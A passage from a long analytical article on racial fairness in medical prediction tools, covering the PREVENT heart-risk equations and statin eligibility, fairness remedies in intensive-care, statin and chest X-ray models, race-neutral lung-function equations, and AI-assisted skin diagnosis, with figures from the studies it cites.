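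PREVENT is now the standard American tool. The 2025 guideline on high blood pressure uses it, and the 2026 guideline on cholesterol uses it instead of the pooled cohort equations. Because PREVENT predicts lower risks, the cholesterol guideline lowered its thresholds, as Khan and Eaton explain in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* (2026). Under the new thresholds, doctors should start a statin at a ten-year risk of 5%. They may consider one from 3%, and also for people aged 30 to 59 whose 30-year risk is at least 10%.

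Two studies have checked PREVENT by racial group. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) followed 361,778 patients in Northern California. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed 542,848 people in Southern California. In the table, a figure above 1 means that a group had more disease than PREVENT predicted. The columns are only roughly comparable because Yan and colleagues measured how steeply observed risk rises with predicted risk, while Au and colleagues divided observed events by predicted events.

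| Group | Heart attack and stroke (Yan) | Same, plus heart failure (Yan) | Same, plus heart failure (Au) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.21 | 1.16 | Not studied |
| White | 1.08 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| Hispanic | 1.03 | 1.02 | Not studied |
| Asian, all | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Filipino | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Korean | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Pacific Islander | Not reported | Not reported | 1.16 |

PREVENT underestimates the risk of heart attack and stroke most for Black patients and overestimates it for Asian patients, as one would expect from a model that doesn't include race. The result for Black patients comes from 631 events, and its confidence interval (1.10 to 1.33) slightly overlaps the one for white patients (1.04 to 1.12), so the size of the difference is uncertain. When heart failure is included, the gap between Black and white patients disappears.

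Many studies combine Pacific Islanders with Asian patients, which would hide the fact that PREVENT underestimates risk for Pacific Islanders and overestimates it for Asian patients. The two studies had conflicting results for Filipino patients, which suggests that health systems should check their own data.

Yan and colleagues found that PREVENT still predicted heart attacks and strokes better than the pooled cohort equations in every racial group, including Black patients. A good model that leaves out race can therefore predict better than a poor model that includes it. We don't know whether adding race would improve PREVENT, because none of these studies compared it with a version that includes race.

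### Who gains and loses a statin recommendation

In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) applied the old and new guidelines to a national survey of 24,199 adults. They counted everyone who already takes a statin or would qualify for one. The firm recommendation now starts at 5% instead of 7.5%, and the wider standard includes everyone who may consider a statin. The researchers calculated the changes before rounding.

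| Group | Firm recommendation, old | Firm recommendation, new | Change, in points | Change under the wider standard, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 47.7% | 43.5% | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| White | 44.6% | 43.1% | −1.5 | +12.5 |
| Hispanic | 34.6% | 33.6% | −1.1 | +12.1 |
| Asian | 34.9% | 34.0% | −0.9 | +11.0 |

Black adults lose the most eligibility under the firm recommendation and gain the least under the wider standard. The study's population figures imply that the share of Black adults who qualify under the wider standard rose from about 52% to 58%, while the share of white adults rose from about 50% to 62%, so white adults are now more likely to qualify. White adults are older on average, which explains some of their eligibility, but Black adults have higher death rates from cardiovascular disease. Diao and colleagues think the shift probably comes from removing race, since the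 old equations gave Black patients a higher baseline risk.

Some of the people who no longer qualify for a statin had little to gain from one, because the old equations exaggerated risk. But PREVENT seems to underestimate the risk of Black patients, so others probably do need one. For example, a Black patient with a predicted risk of 4.5% might have a true risk of 5.4%. If 5% were the point of indifference, this patient would lose only 0.4 points by missing a statin. However, according to Guideline Central, trials show that statins do more good than harm from a risk of about 3%, so the loss is at least 2.4 points. The firm threshold is above the point of indifference, so an error there does more harm, much as it does in a shortage.

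This patient can still get a statin under the wider standard, but only after a discussion with a doctor. These discussions may not go equally well for everyone, because Black and Hispanic adults already take statins less often than white adults at the same level of risk. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) puts the increase in eligible adults under the wider standard at nearly 25 million, mostly because of the new 30-year rule. The survey data can't be used to check whether the 30-year predictions are accurate for any racial group.

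Doctors who are unsure whether to prescribe a statin can order a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries, which measures disease directly and does not depend on race. They can also look for "risk enhancers", or reasons to treat a borderline patient. Epocrates' summary of the guideline, *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026), lists "higher-risk ancestry" as one. So ancestry can still affect who gets a statin, but through a doctor's judgement, which is harder to check for each group than a number in an equation.

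## Attempts to reduce unequal performance in intensive-care, heart-risk and X-ray models

A developer who finds that a model serves one group badly can add or remove race as an input, or change the training data, the training method, the decision threshold or the way a hospital uses the model. Researchers have compared many of these remedies on American patient records. Most helped less than hoped, and some made every group worse off.

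### What each remedy changes

Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all the patients in the data. If 900 of 1,000 patients belong to group A and 100 to group B, A's errors make up most of the average, so the model mostly fits A. The direct remedy is to collect more records from B. An easier one is reweighting, which counts each patient in B nine times so that the two groups have equal influence. Were and colleagues point out that this adds no new information, and the model may fit the quirks of those 100 people. Developers can also generate synthetic patients resembling those in B, but if the generating software was trained on too few people, the artificial records can widen the gap between the groups.

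Another option is to add social variables such as income, neighbourhood and language. These can account for differences that race would otherwise stand in for, but they add noise if they are poorly recorded. Other methods alter the inputs until the racial groups look alike, which may erase clinical information along with information about race.

Fairness constraints change what the training process aims for. Instead of minimising the average error alone, the developer minimises

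average error + λ × (gap between groups)

Here λ sets how heavily training penalizes the gap, and is unrelated to the treatment effect in subgroup net benefit. When λ is zero, the model is trained in the ordinary way. The gap can be a difference in AUROC, error rates or another measure. A related method, worst-group training, gives more weight after each round to whichever group the model currently serves worst, instead of penalizing inequality. Were and colleagues warn that closing one gap can open another, for example between men and women.

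Developers can also train a separate model for each group, although the model for group B would have only 100 training records. They can instead keep one model and change the threshold for each group. If patients in group B with a score of 15% actually have a 10% risk, a hospital that wants to treat patients at 10% risk needs a threshold of 15% for that group. Recalibrating the scores for group B has the same effect.

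The last resort is to restrict the model to the groups it helps, or to stop using it. This ends any harm from the model, but patients for whom it is no longer used return to the care they had before, which may be worse.

### Borrowing records for intensive-care models

A hospital with few patients from one group may have to train its model partly on other hospitals' records. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested the effect of adding records using 12 American hospitals that each had more than 2,000 intensive-care patients in a shared database. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients to the training data, either from the same hospital or from one of the others, and measured the change in accuracy for each racial group.

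The effects were inconsistent across hospitals and racial groups. At one hospital, records from any source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost always reduced it for patients in the "Other" category. At a second hospital, accuracy improved for White patients but sometimes fell considerably for Black patients and those in the "Other" category.

Tan and colleagues tried three rules for choosing a source: take the one with the highest share of patients from the group, the one with the most such patients, or the one whose patients in that group most resemble the hospital's own. None reliably predicted an improvement. With one type of neural network, all three worked for Black patients but not for the other groups.

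Tan and colleagues found a better guide in mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of a group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome. If 10% of a group has the outcome and the model flags 4%, its accuracy for that group cannot exceed 94%. They recommend adding data sources that shrink this difference. The advice is reasonable, but part of the relationship between mean discrepancy and accuracy is simple arithmetic, and a hospital can follow the advice only if it already knows the outcomes of enough patients in the group.

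They also tested recalibration. They set aside 200 patients to fit a curve that converts each score into an observed rate. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the best, median and worst source for each group.

| Source added | Black | Black, recalibrated | Other | Other, recalibrated | White | White, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
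| Median | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that combining new data with recalibration gives the highest best case and a better worst case. Their figures support this only for White patients. Recalibration made the worst case worse for both other groups and lowered the best case for Black patients. They also conclude that choosing good data matters more than recalibrating, but they base this on an unfair comparison between the best source without recalibration and the worst source with it.

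The effect was probably uneven because 78% of the patients at these hospitals were White. A random sample of 200 would include about 31 Black patients and 11 in the "Other" category, so a single curve fitted to the whole sample mostly corrects the scores of White patients.

Small numbers weaken the other results too. A test set of 400 would contain about 21 patients in the "Other" category, so one patient can shift the group's accuracy by about 5 points, and the best and worst results among a dozen sources will be partly due to luck. The researchers repeated the experiment on deaths at a Boston hospital, where adding emergency admissions to the data on urgent admissions cut one group's accuracy by 4.2 points. One table in the paper labels that group Black and another labels it Asian. The urgent data included only 17 Black and 12 Asian patients, so the drop is weak evidence whichever label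 is correct.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of net benefit. If 10% of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 90% accurate but helps nobody. Still, the study shows that extra data can help patients on average while making predictions worse for one group, so a hospital should check how each addition affects each group. Tan and colleagues saw no considerable trade-off between a group's accuracy and overall accuracy, so looking for a data source that helps a small group need not make predictions worse for everyone else.

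### How equal error rates can harm both groups

Many fairness constraints aim for equalised odds, meaning equal error rates across groups. This can have drawbacks, as an invented example shows. In group A, 200 of 1,000 patients have a 20% risk of a disease, and in group B, 500 of 1,000 do. Everyone else has a 5% risk. A model estimates every patient's risk correctly, and doctors treat everyone whose risk is above 10%.

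| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will get the disease | 80 | 125 |
| Share of them treated | 50% | 80% |
| Share of the others treated | 17% | 46% |
| Net benefit, in true positives | 22 | 56 |
| Net benefit with equal error rates | 13 | 42 |

The error rates differ widely even though the model estimates risk correctly and doctors treat patients with the same risk in the same way. They differ because group B has more high-risk patients, so doctors treat a larger share of its members, both among those who will get the disease and those who will not.

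To equalise the rates, the hospital has to act against some patients' interests. The least harmful way is to turn away 123 of the high-risk patients in group B and treat 166 of the low-risk patients in group A, choosing both at random. Doctors then treat 60% of the people in each group who will get the disease and 34% of those who won't. This achieves equalised odds, but it is pure levelling down, because both groups are worse off, including the one with more disease.

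### Fairness constraints in a statin model

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, tested whether the same thing happens with real data. They used insurance records of 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75 who had no history of heart disease or statin use. The estimated ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke ranged from 8.3% for Asian patients to 13.6% for Black patients.

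To value a statin, they assumed that it cuts a person's risk by 27.5%. They based this on trial evidence that risk falls by 22% for each mmol/L of LDL cholesterol removed. A moderate dose removes 43% of LDL cholesterol, or about 1.3 mmol/L for an average patient in this population, and 1 − 0.78^1.3 is about 0.275. If the harm of taking a statin is the same for everyone and cancels the benefit at the threshold t, then treating a person with risk p is worth 0.275 × (p − t). They used thresholds of 7.5% and 20%, from the guidelines of the time.

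Pfohl and colleagues compared ordinary training on everyone with separate models for each group, penalties on differences in performance between groups, and worst-group training. None of the alternatives consistently gave more net benefit than ordinary training. Separate models and one version of worst-group training produced minor gains for some groups, but only because their scores happened to be better calibrated near the threshold. Once they adjusted the thresholds to correct for poor calibration, no method gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training did.

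The researchers then added a penalty for violating equalised odds and gradually increased it. A small penalty did little harm and improved calibration, because the original model had slightly overestimated everyone's risk. A large penalty made the error rates nearly equal but reduced net benefit in every racial group. The predicted risks had bunched around the average, too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. If every prediction were close to 11%, doctors with a 7.5% threshold would treat everyone and doctors with a 20% threshold would treat no one. Error rates would be equal across groups in both cases, because the model would no longer distinguish between patients.

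In this model, the more equal error rates and the lost benefit had largely the same cause. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the benefit, but the gaps in error rates returned and were about as large as under ordinary training, or larger.

The result depends most on whether the records measure outcomes equally well in every group. If doctors miss more heart attacks in Black patients, the model will underestimate their risk, and calibration and net benefit calculated from the same records will not reveal the error. Pfohl and colleagues assumed there was no such problem and did not test for it. Where it exists, they advise checking calibration against another outcome without the same flaw, as researchers did with the care-management algorithm.

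The conclusion also assumes that people at the same risk get the same benefit and harm from a statin, whatever their group, that there is no limit on how many people can have one, and that the hospital can correct the calibration for each group. The setting also favoured ordinary training, because the model used race as an input, so it could already adjust its predictions for each group, and even the smallest group had 165,198 people. A hospital with 200 Asian patients has less reason to expect ordinary training to work well for them. About four in five patients in the data had less than ten years of usable follow-up, so the researchers had to compensate with statistical weights.

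### The same pattern in chest X-rays

The unequal error rates of image classifiers have been well known since *CheXclusion* (2020), an early comparison of how often such models correctly diagnose patients in different groups. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) tested nine ways to improve them. They used two large public collections of X-rays to train models to recognise fractures, collapsed lungs and scans with nothing wrong.

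Their main results concern the last of these tasks. At a fixed threshold, the ordinary model wrongly cleared a larger share of ill Black patients than of ill White patients, which could delay treatment. It also correctly cleared a larger share of healthy Black patients. AUROC and calibration error did not differ significantly between the two groups. One would expect this pattern if a larger share of Black patients' scans were clear, much as in the invented example, so it doesn't show that the model read their scans less well.

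Balancing the data, by showing the model scans from smaller groups more often, was one of the simplest remedies and the most successful. It sometimes beat both ordinary training and separate models, and none of the more elaborate methods for helping the worst-served group did better.

Three of the methods added a penalty for unequal error rates. As Zhang and colleagues increased the penalty, the gaps between ethnic groups shrank to zero, but no group improved on any overall measure of performance. Whenever the model cleared a larger share of healthy patients, it flagged a smaller share of ill ones. Penalties large enough to close the gaps sharply reduced AUROC and worsened calibration. The agreement with the statin study is reassuring, but Stephen Pfohl worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

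The labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' written reports, were a bigger problem than the choice of method. When a radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the software had classed as showing nothing wrong, only 64.1% had been classed correctly. The error rate did not differ significantly by ethnicity or sex, but it was highest for the oldest patients, for whom the models also performed worst, and no adjustment to the training would fix that. The radiologist saw only the reports, so this check could not detect bias in how doctors had originally read the scans.

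Zhang and colleagues used a network that is small by current standards, so newer image models may not have the same gaps or respond to the same remedies. The risk that a model uses race without being given that information is likely to persist, because software can identify a patient's race from an X-ray. Were and colleagues advise developers to check for such shortcuts, but add that the benefit of removing them depends on the case.

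### The case for equal error rates

The objection to levelling down is that it harms some patients and helps none. Were and colleagues adopt an older principle of public health that changes should "level up, and not level down". Zhang and colleagues give a practical reason to improve results for the worst-served group instead of demanding equality. A developer who has the best possible model for that group can always equalize its performance later by degrading the results for everyone else, but it is much harder to start with an equal model and make it good.

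Philosophers who defend equal error rates have three replies. The first is that fairness concerns procedure as well as outcomes. In a criminal trial, an innocent person from one group should not face a higher risk of conviction than an innocent person from another, even if allowing this would reduce mistakes overall. By the same reasoning, an ill patient's chance of a correct diagnosis should not depend on race. The second is that the evidence itself can be unjust. Marginalized people often have records that make them look less deserving than they are, so a model can be accurate given its data and still repeat an injustice. The third is that a person can prefer equal results and still reject any change that leaves everyone worse off.

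Anyone who makes the third reply largely concedes the point for medicine, because the reply rules out the penalties that failed in the statin and X-ray studies. The second reply is a strong reason to examine the labels and inputs, but equalising the error rates would not correct them, because evaluators calculate those rates from the same records.

The comparison with a court trial fits some medical decisions better than others. A court convicts people for the sake of others, but when a treatment is plentiful, the patient who takes it gets both the benefit and the harm. That patient has good reason to want the threshold that best serves patients like them. It would be hard to explain to one of the 123 high-risk patients in group B why they should go without treatment so that two percentages match. When treatment is rationed, however, giving it to one patient means another goes without. Pfohl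 and colleagues accept that a shortage can leave one group with more unmet need than another even if the model is well calibrated, and they want the people affected to help decide what to do.

Unequal error rates are still a useful warning, because they can mean that a model has learned too little about a group. But a good model can also produce them, so an evaluator has to find the cause before trying to remove the difference.

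### Matching the remedy to the cause

The three studies suggest identifying the cause of the unequal result before choosing a remedy, because a remedy for one cause can be useless or harmful for another.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to try first | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Predictions for the group improve as training includes more of its patients | Collect local records, balance the data, test borrowed records one source at a time | Assuming that any extra data will help |
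| Faulty label | The label disagrees with an independent measure more in one group | Change or correct the label | Judging a remedy against the old label |
| Wrong threshold | The model ranks patients well, but observed risk at the cutoff is not what doctors intended | Recalibrate for the group, or adjust its cutoff | Fitting one correction mostly to the majority |
| Real difference in risk | Labels and calibration hold up in every group, and only error rates differ | Keep the model and address the causes of the extra disease | Forcing error rates to match |

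A model can have several of these problems at once. Evaluators should check the label first, because they use it for all the other checks. If the label is faulty, recalibrating the model to it will only bring its predictions closer to the wrong answer.

The hospital should judge any remedy by how it changes net benefit for every group, measured with a label the hospital trusts. Other measures can be misleading. In the hypothetical hospital introduced at the start, group B's net result was −100 per 10,000 patients, from 300 true positives and 3,600 false positives. If recalibrating the model for group B moves 2,000 flagged patients, 60 of whom have the disease, below the 10% threshold, then 240 true positives and 1,660 false positives remain. The net result becomes 240 − 1,660/9, or about +56.

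Group A's result stays at +300, so recalibration helps group B without harming group A. But the model now finds only 48% of group B's 500 ill patients, down from 60%, and an auditor who looked only at that figure would report that the hospital had made the model worse for them. If recalibration had left group B with a negative result, and the alternative was still to treat no one, the hospital should have stopped using the model for that group while it looked for something better.

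## Lung-function equations: equal accuracy, opposite consequences

The models in the earlier cases each served one main decision, so a high score had a clear consequence, such as the offer of a statin or a place on a programme. By contrast, the same breathing test result can qualify a person for treatment or disability pay and disqualify them from a job or an operation. The equations behind these tests are ordinary statistics, not AI, but any score that several institutions use for different purposes can cause the same problem.

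### How a breathing test becomes a diagnosis

Spirometry is a breathing test in which the patient blows as hard as possible into a tube. The machine measures how much air comes out in total (forced vital capacity, or FVC) and in the first second (FEV1). Tall young people have bigger lungs than short old people, so software compares each measurement with the value predicted for a healthy non-smoker of the same age, sex and height. Doctors usually consider 80% to 120% of the prediction normal. Some rules instead use the lower limit of normal, the value that only 5% of healthy people fall below.

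In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, published equations that also used race. They set a lower normal level of lung function for Black and Asian people than for White and Hispanic people. The group's 2022 equation, GLI-Global, gives everyone of the same age, sex and height the same prediction. It is a weighted average of the older equations, so, as *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out, it is "race-neutral" in how doctors use it but not in how it was derived.

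Suppose the old equations predict an FEV1 of 4.0 litres for a White man and 3.4 litres for a Black man of the same age and height, and the new equation predicts 3.7 litres for both. A Black man who blows 2.9 litres drops from 85% of the prediction to 78%, so his result changes from normal to abnormal. A White man who blows 3.1 litres rises from 78% to 84%, so his result changes from abnormal to normal.

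The evidence for adjusting by race was thin. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) traces much of it to a 1974 study of 244 symptom-free men who had worked with asbestos. The Black men had lower lung function on average, and the study emphasised biological explanations over social ones. Yet it found no racial difference in the breathing capacity the men needed for a standard amount of exercise. By 1984 the American Medical Association (AMA) had added a fixed adjustment for Black people to its guide for rating impairment.

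The adjustment also assumes that the "healthy" people in the reference data had undamaged lungs. If pollution or dangerous work had damaged some of their lungs without causing obvious illness, an equation fitted to their results would treat the damage as normal. Harvard Public Health's *Researchers tried to fix a racist lung test. It got complicated* describes a worker with severe symptoms whose results were normal while the machine listed him as Black. After he told his doctors that one of his parents was White, they changed his race in the software, and the same measurements then showed significant disability.

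### Why equal accuracy can hide millions of changes

Madhusoodanan's *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* describes the main attempt to measure the effects of the switch, a 2024 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by James Diao and colleagues. They used data on 369,077 people in the United States and Britain to compare how well the two sets of equations predicted symptoms, use of health care, new lung disease and death. The AUROC, or its equivalent for outcomes over time, never differed by more than about 0.01. For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways, it was 0.786 with race and 0.792 without. For death from any cause within ten years, it was 0.620 either way.

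Diao's team then estimated what would change among the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who could complete a good-quality test:

- 12.5 million people would gain or lose a finding of impaired breathing.
- 8.16 million would get a different impairment rating, which guides decisions on work and compensation.
- 2.28 million would become eligible or ineligible for firefighting jobs.
- 413,000 veterans would get a different amount of disability pay.

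Both results can be true because AUROC measures ranking across all cutoffs, while a diagnosis or a payment depends on one. Removing race moves nearly everyone in a group in the same direction. Their order within the group barely changes, but people near the cutoff cross it. At the lower limit of normal, the new equation flagged more Black participants who had the outcome, and more who did not, for most outcomes studied. It flagged fewer of both among Hispanic and White participants.

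The largest changes were in non-obstructive impairment, in which the lungs move too little air although the airways are not unusually narrow. This finding usually leads to more tests. It rose by 141% among Black people and fell by 69% among White people and 77% among Hispanic people.

The switch had a different effect on obstructive impairment, in which air leaves the lungs too slowly. It reclassified 3.2 million people, of whom 2.64 million were newly classified as having the impairment and 565,000 no longer were. White people accounted for most of the net increase, with about 2 million more cases. The increase of 110,000 among Black people could be due to chance. The classification depends on the ratio of FEV1 to FVC, and the new equation raised the lower limit of that ratio for most groups. The claim that the new equation makes White people look healthier is therefore only partly true.

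### What a more severe result brings

The Black man whose FEV1 fell from 85% to 78% of the prediction would now get a mild impairment rating under the AMA guide and could receive compensation. If his FEV1 is also less than 75% of his FVC, the standard that Diao's team used would bar him from firefighting. If he has lung cancer, a surgeon may now decide his lungs are too weak for surgery. Except in the last row, the table gives the study's estimates for the United States.

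| Decision | What a more severe result brings | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up of non-obstructive impairment | More tests, possibly treatment | 2.34 million more flagged | 5.37 million fewer flagged |
| Firefighting jobs | Disqualification | 754,000 more disqualified | 1.27 million fewer disqualified |
| Moderate or severe impairment rating | More compensation | 638,000 more people | 938,000 fewer people |
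| Veterans' disability pay | Higher payments | $1.10 billion more a year | $0.52 billion less a year |
| Lung transplant, 2020 waiting list | Higher priority | About 21 places forward | About 4 places back |
| Lung cancer surgery | Less chance of an operation | Fewer recommendations | Probably the reverse |

No single net benefit can cover all these rows, because a false positive may lead to an unnecessary scan for a patient in a clinic but deprives a fire department applicant of a career. Each decision therefore needs its own threshold and comparator. The value of a result also depends on whether it is correct, since losing a firefighting job only harms a healthy man but may protect a man with damaged lungs.

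The job figures are mostly hypothetical. They cover adults who have worked around dust or fumes, but few of these adults want to be firefighters, and the country has only about a million active firefighters.

The direction of the changes in disability payments is much more certain than their size. The estimates work out at about $5,100 a year for each of the 216,000 Black veterans who would gain and $3,500 for each of the 150,000 White veterans who would lose. But the study gives these changes as 17.1% and 1.15% of existing pay, which implies that Black and White veterans already receive about $52 billion a year for lung impairment. That would be around half of all spending on veterans' disability pay, although lung conditions make up less than 5% of service-connected disabilities. The study seems to have counted every veteran whose results were low enough, whether or not they had a claim.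 Madhusoodanan reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) also expects a smaller effect.

Transplant candidates are ranked against each other, so when one patient moves up the list, others move down. Of the 1,399 candidates in 2020, 611 would have moved up or down even though their own scores stayed the same. A 72-year-old Black woman would have gained the most, moving up 150 places and waiting 4.6 weeks less. A 61-year-old White man would have lost the most, dropping 80 places and waiting 2.5 weeks longer. The American priority score has not used breathing tests since an update in 2021, but they still affect whether doctors put a patient on the list.

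A 2023 experiment found that surgeons were less likely to recommend removing a lung tumour from a Black patient when they saw race-neutral lung-function results. Bonner, who led the experiment, supports removing race from the equations but warns in Michigan Medicine's *Impacts of the removal of race-correction in lung pulmonary function tests* that this could widen existing gaps in cancer care. Other doctors reply that the old equations may have led surgeons to operate on Black patients whose lungs were too weak. In response to the warning, the VA paused its switch to race-neutral equations in January 2024, when about 30% of its laboratories had already changed.

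How much a new result matters also depends on who uses it. At the University of Colorado, which adopted a similar equation in 2022, a group of specialists weighs many factors before cancer surgery. A lung doctor there told Harvard Public Health that he had seen no dramatic shifts. But insurers and government offices often set disability ratings from a chart based only on the breathing test, so a small change in one number can decide whether a person gets paid.

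### Are the newly flagged people ill?

People whom only the new equation classes as abnormal may have disease that the old equations missed, or they may be healthy and have received a false alarm. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* tracked patients' lung function over time. It used tests of 24,662 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital between 1997 and 2020, according to Epocrates' *Race-neutral equations enhance lung pathology detection in Black patients* (2025). The new equation changed the results of 19.2% of Black patients from normal to abnormal, and those of 15.0% of White patients from abnormal to normal. The FEV1 of these Black patients then declined about as fast as that of Black patients whom both equations classed as abnormal, which suggests that many of them had real disease. These were hospital patients,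 so the finding may not apply to healthy people applying for jobs.

*Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* is more sceptical and reports a false positive rate of 15% for one pattern of impairment. But it counts a result as false when the new equation disagrees with the old one. That assumes the old equation was right, which is the point in dispute. The study did not look at what later happened to patients.

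A hospital that serves many poor patients found changes of similar size. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* reports that 14.7% of Black patients' FEV1 results went from normal to abnormal, and none went the other way. For White patients, 10.0% of results went from abnormal to normal, and for Hispanic patients, 8.3% did. This confirms that the switch affects many real patients, but it doesn't show that the new results are better.

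### Who has switched

The American Thoracic Society, which represents lung specialists, recommended race-neutral equations in 2023 but cannot make anyone use them. Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues surveyed lung specialists in early 2024 for *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (2026). Of the 63 who answered the question, 54% said their laboratory had switched, 30% said it had not and 16% did not know. Only about half could correctly say how results for otherwise identical Black and White patients would compare under each type of equation. Only 66 of the 231 doctors who received the survey replied, nearly all of them at academic hospitals, so the share of all laboratories that had switched was probably lower.

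Some large health systems have switched since then, including Mass General Brigham, as announced in *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Assessments of Lung Function*. The rules that rely on the test results have changed more slowly. Most American states consult some edition of the AMA guide when they decide workers' compensation. In July 2024 its editorial panel agreed to drop race, but a year later Khazanchi and colleagues were still waiting for the published guide to change. They also found that the VA and two federal workplace-safety agencies still required race-based equations in some programmes. A worker whose hospital finds impaired lungs could therefore be assessed as normal in a compensation claim. Social Security avoids this problem because it already uses one standard for all races.

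### Settling conflicts between groups

Black applicants who lose a chance at a job and White veterans who lose pay both have reason to object to the new equation. Were and colleagues want consensus in such conflicts and suggest asking each racial group what it needs. They also recommend that people who know little about the models have community representatives and receive training so that they can take part properly.

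They do not set out a procedure, but other groups have used one. Bioethics Today's *Bridging the Gap* describes how CHAI, a health AI group, agreed on what makes a medical AI tool useful. CHAI reviewed the research, held working groups, surveyed the wider community, brought experts together, and then had the result independently reviewed.

For breathing tests, the participants should include people who could gain and people who could lose from each decision in the table: patients with lung disease, veterans, and current and aspiring firefighters. Surgeons and the staff who run the tests should also take part, as should the agencies that set the rules, because a medical society can change an equation but not a veteran's pay. Before negotiating, everyone would need estimates for each decision and an agreed rule for deciding without consensus, such as the GUIDE panel's 75% majority.

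Critics can object that waiting for consensus favours whoever benefits from the current system. The Thoracic Society's working group failed to agree in 2021 and acted only in 2023, after five more studies and with some members still opposed. Experts can also agree on guidelines that are unfair. In the 1990s the manufacturer Owens Corning relied on consensus guidelines from the Thoracic Society and the AMA to argue that Black workers had to meet a separate standard of impairment to join an asbestos lawsuit. A Maryland judge rejected the argument in 1999.

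Representing each racial group is also difficult. Only one of the 66 doctors surveyed by Brems and colleagues was Black, and a small group can easily be outvoted. Some critics would also say that fair treatment should not be negotiable. David Jones, a Harvard professor who studied race-based medical tools, told Harvard Public Health that White people who lose disability pay were not necessarily receiving it justly before.

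These are good reasons not to let a vote decide which equation is more accurate, since that depends on evidence, but they are weaker reasons against using consensus to decide how to treat the people who lose from the change. Many of those losses are avoidable, because only the transplant list has a fixed number of places. The government could raise Black veterans' pay without cutting anyone else's. Khazanchi and colleagues suggest accepting the old equations for a limited time to soften the change, although they insist the old results were no more correct than the new ones. This would cost money, and some White veterans would temporarily receive more than Black veterans with the same lungs.

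Other conflicts would shrink if institutions relied less on the equation. Khazanchi and colleagues want disability ratings to give more weight to what a person can do and avoid cutoffs where a tiny difference changes the payment. By the mid-20th century, Social Security considered exercise tests the best measure of whether someone could work, but it turned to breathing tests because it had thousands of people to assess. A fire department has far fewer applicants, so it could test whether they can climb stairs in full gear, which requires no prediction of what is normal for their race.

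## Models in use: skin diagnosis by doctors and triage by language models

Lung-function results affect people differently because institutions use the same number for different decisions. Even for a single decision, how much a racial group benefits can depend on who or what receives the model's output, and testing the model alone doesn't show this. A doctor may accept a good suggestion about one patient and dismiss an equally good one about another. When AI models share their answers with each other, they may reach a decision that none of them would have made alone.

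### Skin diagnosis with an evenly accurate model

*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors from 39 countries. The doctors looked at photographs of skin disease, with no other information about the patient, and typed up to three possible diagnoses. When the AI model suggested a different disease, the doctor could put it first, add it to the list or ignore it. Most of the 364 photographs showed one of eight diseases, including eczema, Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin.

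Without help, dermatologists listed the right disease for 38% of the photographs and primary care doctors for 19%. These figures are low partly because a single photograph shows much less than an examination. Across all participants, accuracy was 4 percentage points lower on dark skin than on light skin.

The developers had trained the model on a diverse set of photographs, and for the eight main diseases it was about as accurate on dark skin (58%) as on light skin (56%). It also helped both kinds of doctor considerably.

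| Eight main diseases | Dermatologists | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct, without AI | 27% | 13% |
| First diagnosis correct, with AI | 36% | 22% |
| Right disease on the list, without AI | 37% | 17% |
| Right disease on the list, with AI | 60% | 47% |

But the accuracy gap between light and dark skin grew by 5 points among primary care doctors, on both measures. Together with the averages, this implies that their first diagnosis improved from roughly 14% to 24% correct on light skin, and from roughly 11% to 16% on dark skin. The gap did not widen significantly among dermatologists.

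An evenly accurate model can have this effect because the doctor still has to judge each suggestion. The rash of Lyme disease is typically a red or pink bullseye on light skin, but it can look brown, purple or black on darker skin. A doctor who has rarely seen it on darker skin may reject a correct suggestion. Groh and colleagues offer a similar explanation but did not test it directly. It fits their finding that primary care doctors with mostly or only white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin before they saw the model's suggestion.

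The layout of the display also affected accuracy. When the button for putting the AI's suggestion first was at the bottom of the list instead of the top, the accuracy of the first diagnosis was 12 points lower for dermatologists and 7 points lower for primary care doctors, about as much as the model had added.

### Should doctors use a tool that widens a gap?

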